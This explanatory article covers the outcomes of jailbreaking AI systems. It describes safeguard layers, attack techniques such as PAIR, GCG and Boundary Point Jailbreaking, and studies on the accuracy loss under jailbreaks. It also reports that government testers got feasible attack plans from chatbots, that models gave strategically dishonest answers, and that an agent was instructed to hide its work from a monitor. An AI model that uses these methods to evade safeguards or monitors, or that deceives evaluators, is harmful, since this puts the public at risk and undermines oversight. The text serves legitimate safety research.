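# Outcomes of jailbreaking AI systems: benefits, errors, data loss, lawbreaking and loss of control

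## What jailbreaking is, and what is claimed for and against it

Jailbreaking an AI system means getting it to do something that its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard is any measure against harmful help, such as training a chatbot to decline to explain how to build a weapon, filtering its answers, or suspending a user's account. A jailbreak is the input or method a user uses to get past these measures, and it is often only text typed into the ordinary chat box.

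The term came to AI from phones and game consoles. It may have originated in Unix, an operating system on which administrators could confine a program to a walled-off part of the disk, the "jail". Owners of early iPhones made the word common when they removed Apple's restrictions to install software that Apple did not offer. In *Jailbreaking large language models*, the Italian pediatricians Mondillo, Colosimo and colleagues (2024) saw the same wish to unlock new functions among users of ChatGPT, and contrasted it with the risk that patients would get dangerous medical advice. The comparison with phones makes jailbreaking AI look slightly more acceptable than it is. People who jailbreak a phone alter a device they own and mostly bear the results themselves, but people who jailbreak a chatbot use another party's machine, and what they do with its answer may affect others who had no say.

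Official definitions differ on whether jailbreaking must aim at harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, defines jailbreaking prompts as ones that aim to make a system "produce harmful content". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, requires only that the attack be "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", with misuse as the typical purpose. Under the first definition, a beneficial jailbreak is almost a contradiction. NIST's definition leaves that possibility open, and it fits the cases better, because safeguards also block harmless requests and a user who gets past such a block has still jailbroken the system.

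### The layers a jailbreak has to pass

Large developers use several safeguards. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on human feedback and examples of known attacks until it declines certain kinds of requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, check the request, the answer or both, and block what they classify as harmful. In account enforcement, which is slower, the developer looks for patterns of misuse in past conversations and cuts off the users responsible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also lists access controls, which determine who can use a model.

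This stacking is known as defense in depth. Every layer fails sometimes, but an attacker has to get past all of them. If a user talks a model into answering a forbidden question, a classifier may still block the answer. If the classifier misses it, the provider may later review the exchange and close the account before the user gets to the next question, and dangerous projects tend to need many questions. The sentence "researchers jailbroke the model" can therefore mean that they got a complete answer out of a public product and kept the account, or that a bare model running on their own computer, with no outer layers, produced some text instead of a refusal.

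Jailbreaks also vary in breadth. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates jailbreaks that unblock one specific harmful behavior from universal ones, which unblock a wide range. It ranks minor jailbreaks below both. These unblock only the probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block as a safety margin.

Some jailbreaks still get past these layers, so their outcomes matter. The research group FAR.AI, for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tested leading models against widely accessible jailbreaks in bioweapons and offensive hacking, two of the areas where developers have worked hardest on safeguards. Multiple models fell short of what FAR.AI considers a minimal standard. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Mrinank Sharma, who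 led the company's safeguards research, on a more modest aim. He said the effort a jailbreak takes is what counts, since enough effort deters a lot of people.

### Three things that are not jailbreaking

People blame jailbreaking for many problems that have other causes. They most commonly confuse it with prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of text in a résumé that makes the employer's screening software give the applicant a glowing rating. Here the software's user, the employer, is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to get around the rules. The software developer Willison (2024) complained of constantly seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

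The line between jailbreaking and injection is less clear than the résumé case suggests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse) and an injection by its mechanism (text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user). Under that wider definition of injection, a customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection, even though the model's safety training was not involved. One attack can also be both, since an outsider can plant text that jailbreaks the model. The useful questions for sorting outcomes are who wrote the offending text and whom it worked against.

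Altering the weights of an open model is different from using a prompt to get around its refusals. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. In May 2026 researchers removed the refusal behavior from models by Meta and Google in minutes, on consumer hardware. The altered model needs no special prompt, and the developer can't recall a copy on a private computer or stop its use by suspending an account. By contrast, when someone publishes a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can try to patch it.

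An AI agent, meaning a system that acts through tools such as running code or editing files, can do damage even when nobody has jailbroken it. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent might delete the only copy of a database. The *International AI Safety Report* would call that a malfunction, because the system failed to operate as its developer or user intended. Such accidents are good evidence about agents in general, but they reveal little about jailbreaking unless a comparison shows that jailbroken agents have more of them.

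### The claims, and who bears the outcomes

Defenders of jailbreaking make three main claims for it and critics make six against it. They do not concern the same people.

| Claim | What it asserts | Who mainly gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Breaking safeguards exposes weaknesses that developers can then fix | The developer, and through it the public |
| Novel outputs | Safeguards suppress original or useful material | The user |
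| Wrongly blocked help | Users with a legitimate need get an answer that an overcautious safeguard refused | The user |
| Errors | Answers under a jailbreak are less accurate | The user, and anyone who relies on the answer |
| Malfunction | The system stops working as its developer or user intended | The user; bystanders, if it controls equipment |
| Data loss | An agent deletes, corrupts or leaks files | Whoever owns the data |
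| Lawbreaking | Jailbroken help makes crimes easier, or the jailbreak is itself unlawful | Victims; the user, who risks a ban or a lawsuit |
| Norm violations | The system produces abusive, sexual or deceptive material | The people it targets; the developer's reputation |
| Loss of control | The system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it | Potentially everyone |

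Jailbreaking is contentious mostly because the benefits in the table go largely to people who chose to jailbreak, while several of the harms fall on people who did not. The risk of wrong answers falls on the user who accepted it, but a user who gets help with a fraud puts other people's savings at risk.

Robustness looks like the one benefit that everyone shares, but only if the developer hears about the weakness and the repair does less harm than it prevents. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which gives ordinary programmers a legitimate reason to want a way round it. Wrongly blocked help is a real grievance, however common or rare it is.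 Communications of the ACM gives the example of nuclear physics students whose search terms set off a refusal.

An ordinary jailbreak prompt changes only the conversation in which it is used, and the model stays the same for everyone else. The same article's warning that anyone who types information into a language model could be dealing with a jailbroken version is therefore too broad. It makes sense for altered open-weight models that somebody hosts and offers to others. The article is more convincing when it quotes Kai Shu, a computer scientist at Emory University, on how a model's output can harm other people through misinformation, toxic language and phishing code.

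Accurate answers can also be unsafe, so errors and harm are less closely linked than the table suggests. Mondillo and colleagues asked two versions of ChatGPT, with and without a jailbreak, for the drug treatment of bacterial pneumonia in a child weighing 20 kilograms. The drugs and doses in the answers agreed with pediatric guidelines. The doctors were still worried, because a parent often cannot tell a bacterial infection from a viral one and might give a child the right dose of the wrong medicine. The demonstration used only a couple of questions on models that are now old, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

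### What an attack success rate counts

Much of the technical literature reports a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of prohibited requests that a jailbreak gets past the safeguards. Readers easily mistake it for a measure of danger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that even the name is misleading, because the figure counts goals rather than attacks. If a tester tries a request many times and one try works, the request normally counts as a success. If each independent try has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, that chance is about 60% after ninety tries, though the attack is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such a score with one from a single try to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year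 survival under the old one.

A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results in several ways. One method counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which gave one of the attacks 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A second AI model, asked to judge whether the answers were specific and convincing, accepted 4 of the 150 (2.7%). When the researchers read the final answers from one of the three models, they found that 31 of 50 merely restated the request. Neither figure can be taken as the true success rate, because the models are small, some of them are old, and nobody had checked the stricter judge against human verdicts. But a success rate that can change by 93 percentage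 points with the scoring method is not enough on its own to support a conclusion about harm.

A judge's mistakes can even create differences between systems where there are none. Let α be the true rate of success. The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two systems that both truly give way half the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 60% and the other 46%, purely because the judge errs in different directions. The requests themselves can be at fault as well. In one widely used set, the "prohibited" questions included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activity, the researchers found one clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline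 cases and two that broke no rule.

The scores still have value, because a single confirmed success proves that a weakness exists. A low score can understate that weakness, since a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. But the scores don't measure whether an answer has any effect in the world. The answer may be wrong, and experiments have measured a "jailbreak tax", a loss of accuracy when a model answers under a jailbreak. It may also repeat what a search engine would have found, or the person who obtained it, very often a researcher, may never use it.

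### What would have happened anyway

An outcome of jailbreaking is something that would not have happened, or would have happened less, without the jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same idea in its term "marginal risk", which means how much releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely deployed software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can already do. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker a great deal. Today the same jailbreak, producing the same output, would reveal only a flaw that every security scanner detects, so the attacker's gain would be zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale. Similarly, in the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic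 found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws as the jailbroken one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, so outside checks are desirable, but that interest is not a reason to dismiss the test.

The defense that a user could have got the same help elsewhere is weaker than it first appears. The other source may be slower or require skill that the user lacks. It may also be another model with poor safeguards, in which case every developer could use the argument to excuse itself by pointing to another. The *International AI Safety Report* raises a related worry that each model release may add only a small, acceptable amount of risk while the total grows substantially.

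The test applies just as strictly to the benefits, though their defenders apply it less often. A jailbreak deserves little credit for revealing a weakness that the developer's own testers would have found a week later. It also deserves little credit for helping a student whose question was refused, if the student could have got the same explanation from a textbook or by plainly stating the purpose of the question.

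Some kinds of evidence answer the counterfactual question much better than others. An experiment can answer it directly, by giving the same task to a model with and without a jailbreak, or to people with and without AI help, but only for particular models under artificial conditions, and models soon become outdated. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, supplies what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof" that something can happen, but doesn't show how often it does. Case reports show that something did happen to real people outside a laboratory. They rarely reveal what the offender would have done with a search engine instead, and they cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks led to nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms are limited for most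 risks. Where there are few cases or none, as with loss of control, researchers have to rely on theoretical argument. It can show that a danger follows from certain assumptions about how AI systems behave, but researchers still have to test those assumptions.

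## Experiments on errors in jailbroken answers

A jailbroken model may still answer badly. The claim that jailbroken answers contain more errors means that the same model would have answered the same question better if its safeguards had not been in the way. To test this, researchers need to know the right answer and how accurate the model is without a jailbreak, but for harmful requests they usually know neither.

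### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

Few people can tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work, and testing them would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that even an expert who found the instructions faulty couldn't tell from them alone whether the jailbreak had made them worse or the model had never known how to build a bomb. The expert would also need to see what the same model writes without safeguards.

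Many early researchers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how much this overstated the attacks' success. When they tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, they mostly got vacuous or incoherent answers. They paid five people to rate how far each of 1,361 answers complied with a forbidden request. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher on average than the human raters did. Souly and colleagues built a grader in which an AI model scores how specific and convincing an answer is and gives refusals zero. Its average bias was about 0.01. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) also reported that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, meaning fluent text with made-up content.

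*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that, without being jailbroken, respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle mistakes that make it useless. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, ran several graders on 154 answers of this kind. The StrongREJECT scoring method passed 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and four other methods passed between 57% and 82%. Wu and colleagues' own grader, which breaks an answer into steps and checks each one against web sources, still passed 42.2%. Nobody had confirmed that all 154 answers were wrong, so some of those passes may be correct.

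Wu and colleagues applied the same grader to samples of answers that four public benchmarks had already labeled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected between 22% and 51% of the sample from each of three benchmarks, and none from the fourth. No human expert determined whether the grader or the original labels were correct.

Matching human judgment more closely doesn't solve the problem if the humans weren't judging truth. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that strips irrelevant text out of an answer before an AI model grades it, and the system agrees with human labels on 97% of 330 answers. But the labelers marked whether an answer was complete, clear and on topic, so a confident but false answer could meet their criteria.

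Researchers also can't just trust the strictest grader, because which grader is stricter can depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that one AI grader rated an attack successful in 79 of 150 cases, while another rated it successful in only 10. For a different attack, the second grader's count was higher.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks make a model less able, as well as more willing. They applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse. They then applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. Both models would have answered without a jailbreak, so any change in the answers had to come from a change in ability. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers most. The exam questions had an answer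 key, but GPT-4o had no reason to refuse them, so the jailbreaks in that test were not getting past a safeguard.

### Making mathematics forbidden

Nikolić and colleagues closed that gap by taking harmless questions with known answers and making models refuse them. They gave some of Meta's Llama 3.1 models a standing instruction not to answer questions on mathematics or biology, and trained others on examples of refusals. With either method, the version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) refused more than 95% of mathematics questions.

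For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the researchers relied on its existing safeguards. They reworded school mathematics problems to sound dangerous, for example by changing apples to bombs, and Claude refused about 93% of them. Strange wording can cause mistakes by itself, so they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if Claude solved its harmless version.

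With the right answers known, they could define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak:

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school word problems. If a jailbroken copy solved 47%, the tax would be (93.9 − 47) / 93.9, or about 50%. The worst attack on these problems had a tax of 91%, which means the model's accuracy fell to roughly 8.5%.

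Accuracy when jailbroken is measured only on the questions that the model answers, so an attack can have no tax and still be nearly useless. On the biosecurity questions, where Llama 3.1 70B had a baseline of 79.2%, one attack preserved most of the model's accuracy but got answers to fewer than 20% of the questions. Even with no tax, the model would have answered at most 16% of the full set correctly (0.20 × 79.2%). A hypothetical attack that unlocked every question at a tax of 50% would produce right answers to about 40% and wrong answers to the other 60%. A user without the answer key couldn't tell which were which, whereas a refusal at least shows the user that the attack has failed.

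Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on five benchmarks, which covered biosecurity knowledge, grade-school problems, competition mathematics and the reworded problems. Three attacks caused little or no loss of accuracy: countering the instruction to refuse, retraining the model to answer, and showing it many examples of compliance. The largest losses came from attacks that used a second AI model to rewrite the request, and reached 92% in mathematics. Attacks with similar success rates often differed greatly in how much accuracy they lost. Since some attacks restored nearly all of the original accuracy, the refusal training can't have destroyed the knowledge, and the losses came from the attacks themselves.

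The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, was not higher on harder problems. PAIR, the most damaging attack, reduced the model's accuracy by over 80% on the hardest competition problems, but by even more on grade-school arithmetic. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as the versions with 8 and 70 billion. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model tested with its real safeguards, PAIR and a similar attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and no attack had a tax above 26%. The headline figure of 92% therefore comes from the more artificial part of the experiment.

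Huang and colleagues object that mathematics and biology questions may not represent what malicious users ask. The earlier tests offer some support for this. PAIR, which reduced accuracy in mathematics the most, was one of the most effective attacks when Souly and colleagues graded answers to forbidden requests. The likely reason is that changing one number in a word problem changes the answer, whereas a request for advice on fraud can be loosely paraphrased and still produce useful advice. The StrongREJECT grader also gives convincing answers higher scores, so it may have missed errors that an answer key would catch.

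The objection is weaker for requests for a procedure. Wu and colleagues sampled 807 requests and answers from five jailbreak datasets and found that about 40% of the answers consisted of steps in a set order. One wrong step can ruin such an answer, much as it would ruin a calculation.

### More capable models lose less

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) repeated the measurement on newer models and got a much less reassuring result. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguise the request in some kind of code. The researchers used harmless questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology, as stand-ins for questions about biological weapons.

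Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to think as long as possible before answering. The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy under all 28 jailbreaks for three of the five benchmarks. The last column covers all five benchmarks, and its middle four values are calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Model | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Biosecurity knowledge (WMDP) | Gene-cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | Average tax |
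|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

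Most of the 7.7% comes from the gene-cloning benchmark, where the best configuration lost about a quarter of its accuracy. It lost an average of about 3.5% on the other four benchmarks. The tax can mislead as a measure of danger, because someone trying to misuse the model would care about its accuracy once jailbroken. On the cloning problems, Opus 4.6 had a higher tax with maximum thinking than without it, yet its jailbroken accuracy rose from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax rose only because baseline accuracy improved even more.

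The losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning. Across the models, the tax averaged 21.8% on the graduate-level science questions and 12.0% on the biosecurity questions, which mostly test recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that dealing with a complicated jailbreak competes with working through the problem, and that small errors then compound from step to step. They didn't test this explanation directly, and five benchmarks that also differ in length and subject are weak evidence for it.

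There is better evidence on why stronger models lose less performance. In transcripts from three models answering the science questions, Opus 4.5 could decode disguised requests that Haiku 4.5 could not, and success at decoding correlated strongly with answering correctly (0.79). Haiku often failed before it had understood the question. Jailbreaks that don't use codes also lowered Haiku's performance considerably, but most of the representative ones lowered performance by only a few percent in Sonnet 4 and stronger models. Longer jailbreaks also tended to lower performance more than short ones.

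An attacker can choose the best jailbreak, so an average over 28 of them is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. Under the strongest in the set, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost about 2% of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also tried this attack with 25 harmful biology requests on three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, and the classifiers let through 92% to 100% of the exchanges. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifiers. Some elaborate codes did so more than half the time, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy when they were used. If every attack that got past the classifiers reduced accuracy this much, the loss would be a useful second safeguard. Boundary Point Jailbreaking largely avoids the loss, probably because it targets the classifier and doesn't change the question the model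 receives.

Results differed when the model had to carry out a task instead of answering a question. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave open-ended biology research tasks to an agent based on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered performance much more on these tasks than on the question tests.

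It is unclear how far the 40% applies to real misuse. Zhu and colleagues told the agent to keep its work in code throughout so that a monitor would not notice it, but the agent only partly succeeded. The loss might be smaller for a more skillful attacker and larger for one who had to hide everything. AgentHarm, an earlier test of agents, found little loss of ability, though it used only one jailbreak.

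### Why capability helped Claude and size did not help Llama

Nikolić and colleagues found that a larger model offered no protection against the jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy in jailbroken answers, while Zhu and colleagues found that a more capable model did. The choice of attacks probably explains most of the difference. The attacks that reduced Llama's accuracy the most use a second AI model to rewrite the question before Llama receives it. If the rewriting drops a number or changes a condition, Llama can't recover the original, however capable it is. The attacks on Claude used fixed templates that wrapped or encoded the question. A model that can decode the text recovers the whole question, so greater ability can help.

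The two experiments roughly agree where they overlap. Both teams tested an attack called GCG. It barely reduced the performance of the Claude models at any level of capability, and it reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 70B far less than a rewriting attack with a similar success rate did.

The two results can both be true, partly because a model's size is not the same as its capability. The three Llama models belong to one generation and differ mainly in their number of parameters, whereas the Claude models span several releases. Part of the Claude models' improvement came from letting Opus 4.6 think for longer, which cut its loss on the graduate-level science questions from about 17% to under 6%. A bigger model of the same kind may therefore gain little against attacks that garble the question, while a model that reasons better gains a lot against attacks that only disguise it.

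The evidence for the trend with capability still comes only from Claude models. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models and ask for replications. Later work by Wu and by Huang improves the grading of answers, but neither repeats the comparison between stronger and weaker models. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, and if the trend has continued, their loss should be even smaller.

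### How far to trust the low figures

Multiple-choice scores understate the damage, because guessing alone scores about 25% when there are four options. On the biosecurity questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a loss of a third, but it lost 47% of its accuracy above the guessing level. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%. Guessing therefore can't explain why the strongest models do well, though it does make the weaker ones look better than they are.

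The test also gave the models help that a real request wouldn't provide. In half of the prompting strategies, the model first reasoned about the disguised question and then received the answer options in plain text. Those options may reveal what the question was about. Someone asking how to make something wouldn't have a list of four possible methods, one of them correct, to give the model.

For each jailbreak and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompting strategies and reported the best score. They did the same for the baseline, so the method doesn't simply favor jailbreaks, and it is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve. But no single strategy was best in more than about 20% of cases, and choosing the best one takes an answer key or a lot of trial and error. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum and uses it once should expect a worse result,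 by several percentage points for most of the jailbreaks.

A more basic uncertainty is whether the performance loss that Zhu and colleagues measured on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones, as they assume. The work on strategic dishonesty gives a reason to doubt this, because the models in that research gave subtly wrong answers precisely when a request was harmful. The real loss on dangerous requests could therefore be larger than 7.7%, and so far nobody has a good way to measure it. Nikolić and colleagues suggested that developers give researchers access to models without safeguards, along with harmful tasks whose results can be checked, for example in computer security.

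All the authors work for Anthropic. Their finding that an attack gets past the company's own classifiers with little loss is more credible because it is unflattering to the company. But the paper also advertises how capable the models are, and outsiders can't easily repeat the work because Anthropic is withholding the full jailbreak templates to prevent misuse.

### What the errors mean for users and developers

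Casual users are the most exposed to the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking. They are likely to take whatever jailbreak is at hand, perhaps on a small or free model, and have no baseline to compare the answer with. The errors are also easy to miss. In one of the problems that Nikolić and colleagues reworded, a jailbroken model had to work out how many more kilograms of goods one drug smuggler earned than another after 20 shipments. It gave a detailed explanation but answered 7 instead of 20, though it had solved the harmless version of the same problem. A similar error in a dose or a wiring diagram could injure someone.

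Users who switch to an altered open-weight model avoid the complicated prompts, but they may get a different kind of error. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examined models that researchers had retrained to comply with harmful requests. Those retrained through reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for certain behavior, agreed to requests even when they couldn't fulfill them. When asked about things that don't exist, they nearly always made up an answer. The problem shrank substantially after a short round of further training that rewarded them for admitting when they couldn't do something. So a model can remain as accurate as before on ordinary tests but stop admitting when it doesn't know something.

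Errors in jailbroken answers give the public some protection when the attacker is unskilled, the model is weak and the jailbreak is clumsy, since a terrorist with a faulty recipe is less dangerous than one with a good recipe. They don't protect against capable attackers, who should worry developers most. A capable attacker can choose a jailbreak that reduces accuracy only slightly, ask the same question several times and check the answers against other sources. An expert can also spot and fix a mistake that would defeat a beginner.

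The protection also shrinks as models improve. Averaged over the 28 jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking was more accurate on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 was with no jailbreak. If Sonnet 4.5 was accurate enough to cause concern, then so is a jailbroken Opus 4.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on a meaningful jailbreak tax in their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. The evidence supports this conclusion for question answering by the strongest models, but it is much less clear for long agent tasks, because the losses were large and the test was rough.

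Developers could also try to cause the errors on purpose. *Training with Honeypots* tested whether training can make a model fail more safely, so that any harmful-looking answers that get through are vague or impractical. Across several models and attacks, the training reduced, on average, both the number of successful attacks and the usefulness of the answers that still got through, without hurting performance on normal tasks. This is a better approach than relying on jailbreaks to degrade the answers, because developers can test it before release. However, people who jailbreak a model for legitimate reasons may get the same unusable answers. The training also does nothing about harms that don't depend on accuracy, such as the harm from a threatening message.

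## Tests of whether jailbroken answers help attackers

A jailbroken answer can be accurate and still give an attacker no uplift, meaning the attacker does no better with AI help than with other available tools. Most testers check only whether a chatbot will produce dangerous material and whether that material looks sound. To measure uplift, researchers also need people who attempt the same task without the AI. Few researchers have made this comparison, because it is slow and expensive.

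### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: an explosives attack meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly split the chatbots between the scenarios, two to each.

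GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that the prompts triggered safeguards every time. Because the testers used the public products, these safeguards included account suspensions as well as refusals and removed information. The testers got past them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. That is a much better check than asking another AI model whether an answer sounds convincing, and it suggests that the jailbreaks had not filled the plans with errors that would make them fail. But nobody carried out any part of an attack, so the check doesn't show whether someone with such a plan could get the materials, do the work and avoid arrest.

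According to GAO, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots combined existing material into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This is the most important finding in the tests and also the least well supported, because no group prepared the same plans without AI, so "weeks or months" is an untimed estimate. If a competent person with a search engine could have done the job in three days, the chatbots would still have saved time, but far less. GAO also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

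### What Cisco's 88% counts

In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The rest of the headline gave attack success rates of 88%, a widely seen figure that has less to do with weapons than the headline suggests.

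That number matches one from a different test, which Cisco had published in May. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) analyzed 6,986 attacks on 15 models in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and 43.47% of the time with it on. Grok was not among the three chatbots in the July story. The success rate was 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and lowest, at 7.89%, against one of Amazon's models.

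The 88% is the share of attempts against the worst-scoring model in which the attacker reached a goal, according to Cisco's scoring system. The goals included many kinds of misbehavior, such as getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. Across the 15 models, success rates by subject ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, so an average over subjects is a poor guide to any one of them. Cisco's team also picked some of the prompts because they tend to work, and tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product may have. Conley and Chang warn against reading the scores as an "absolute ground-truth harm rate".

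Three leading chatbots gave out bioweapons information in five turns, which is a failure of their safeguards even if a library would have supplied the same information.

### Large gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people working with and without AI. The team, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used only the internet, and others could also use various mid-2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds stayed in one group, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

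Novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. Experts answered four of the task sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting as much from the AI as they could have.

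On one long virology problem, the gain from AI disappeared. People without AI scored 0.582 and people with it scored 0.534, which is statistically about the same. The researchers suspect this happened because they gave everyone the key published paper for that problem, when finding the right source would otherwise have been the hard part. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the models refused some requests and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

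The models in this study had their safeguards on, and 89.6% of the people using the models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. But it is at least as likely that people's questions seldom triggered the safeguards, because technical questions about biology often look harmless. In that case, most participants got their uplift without a jailbreak, and the study provides little evidence about what a jailbreak would add.

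### Small gains in a laboratory

Answering questions about biology is easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory, run through the research group Active Site. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, tried to work out, without being taught, how to do five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants did not have to get past that safeguard.

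Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

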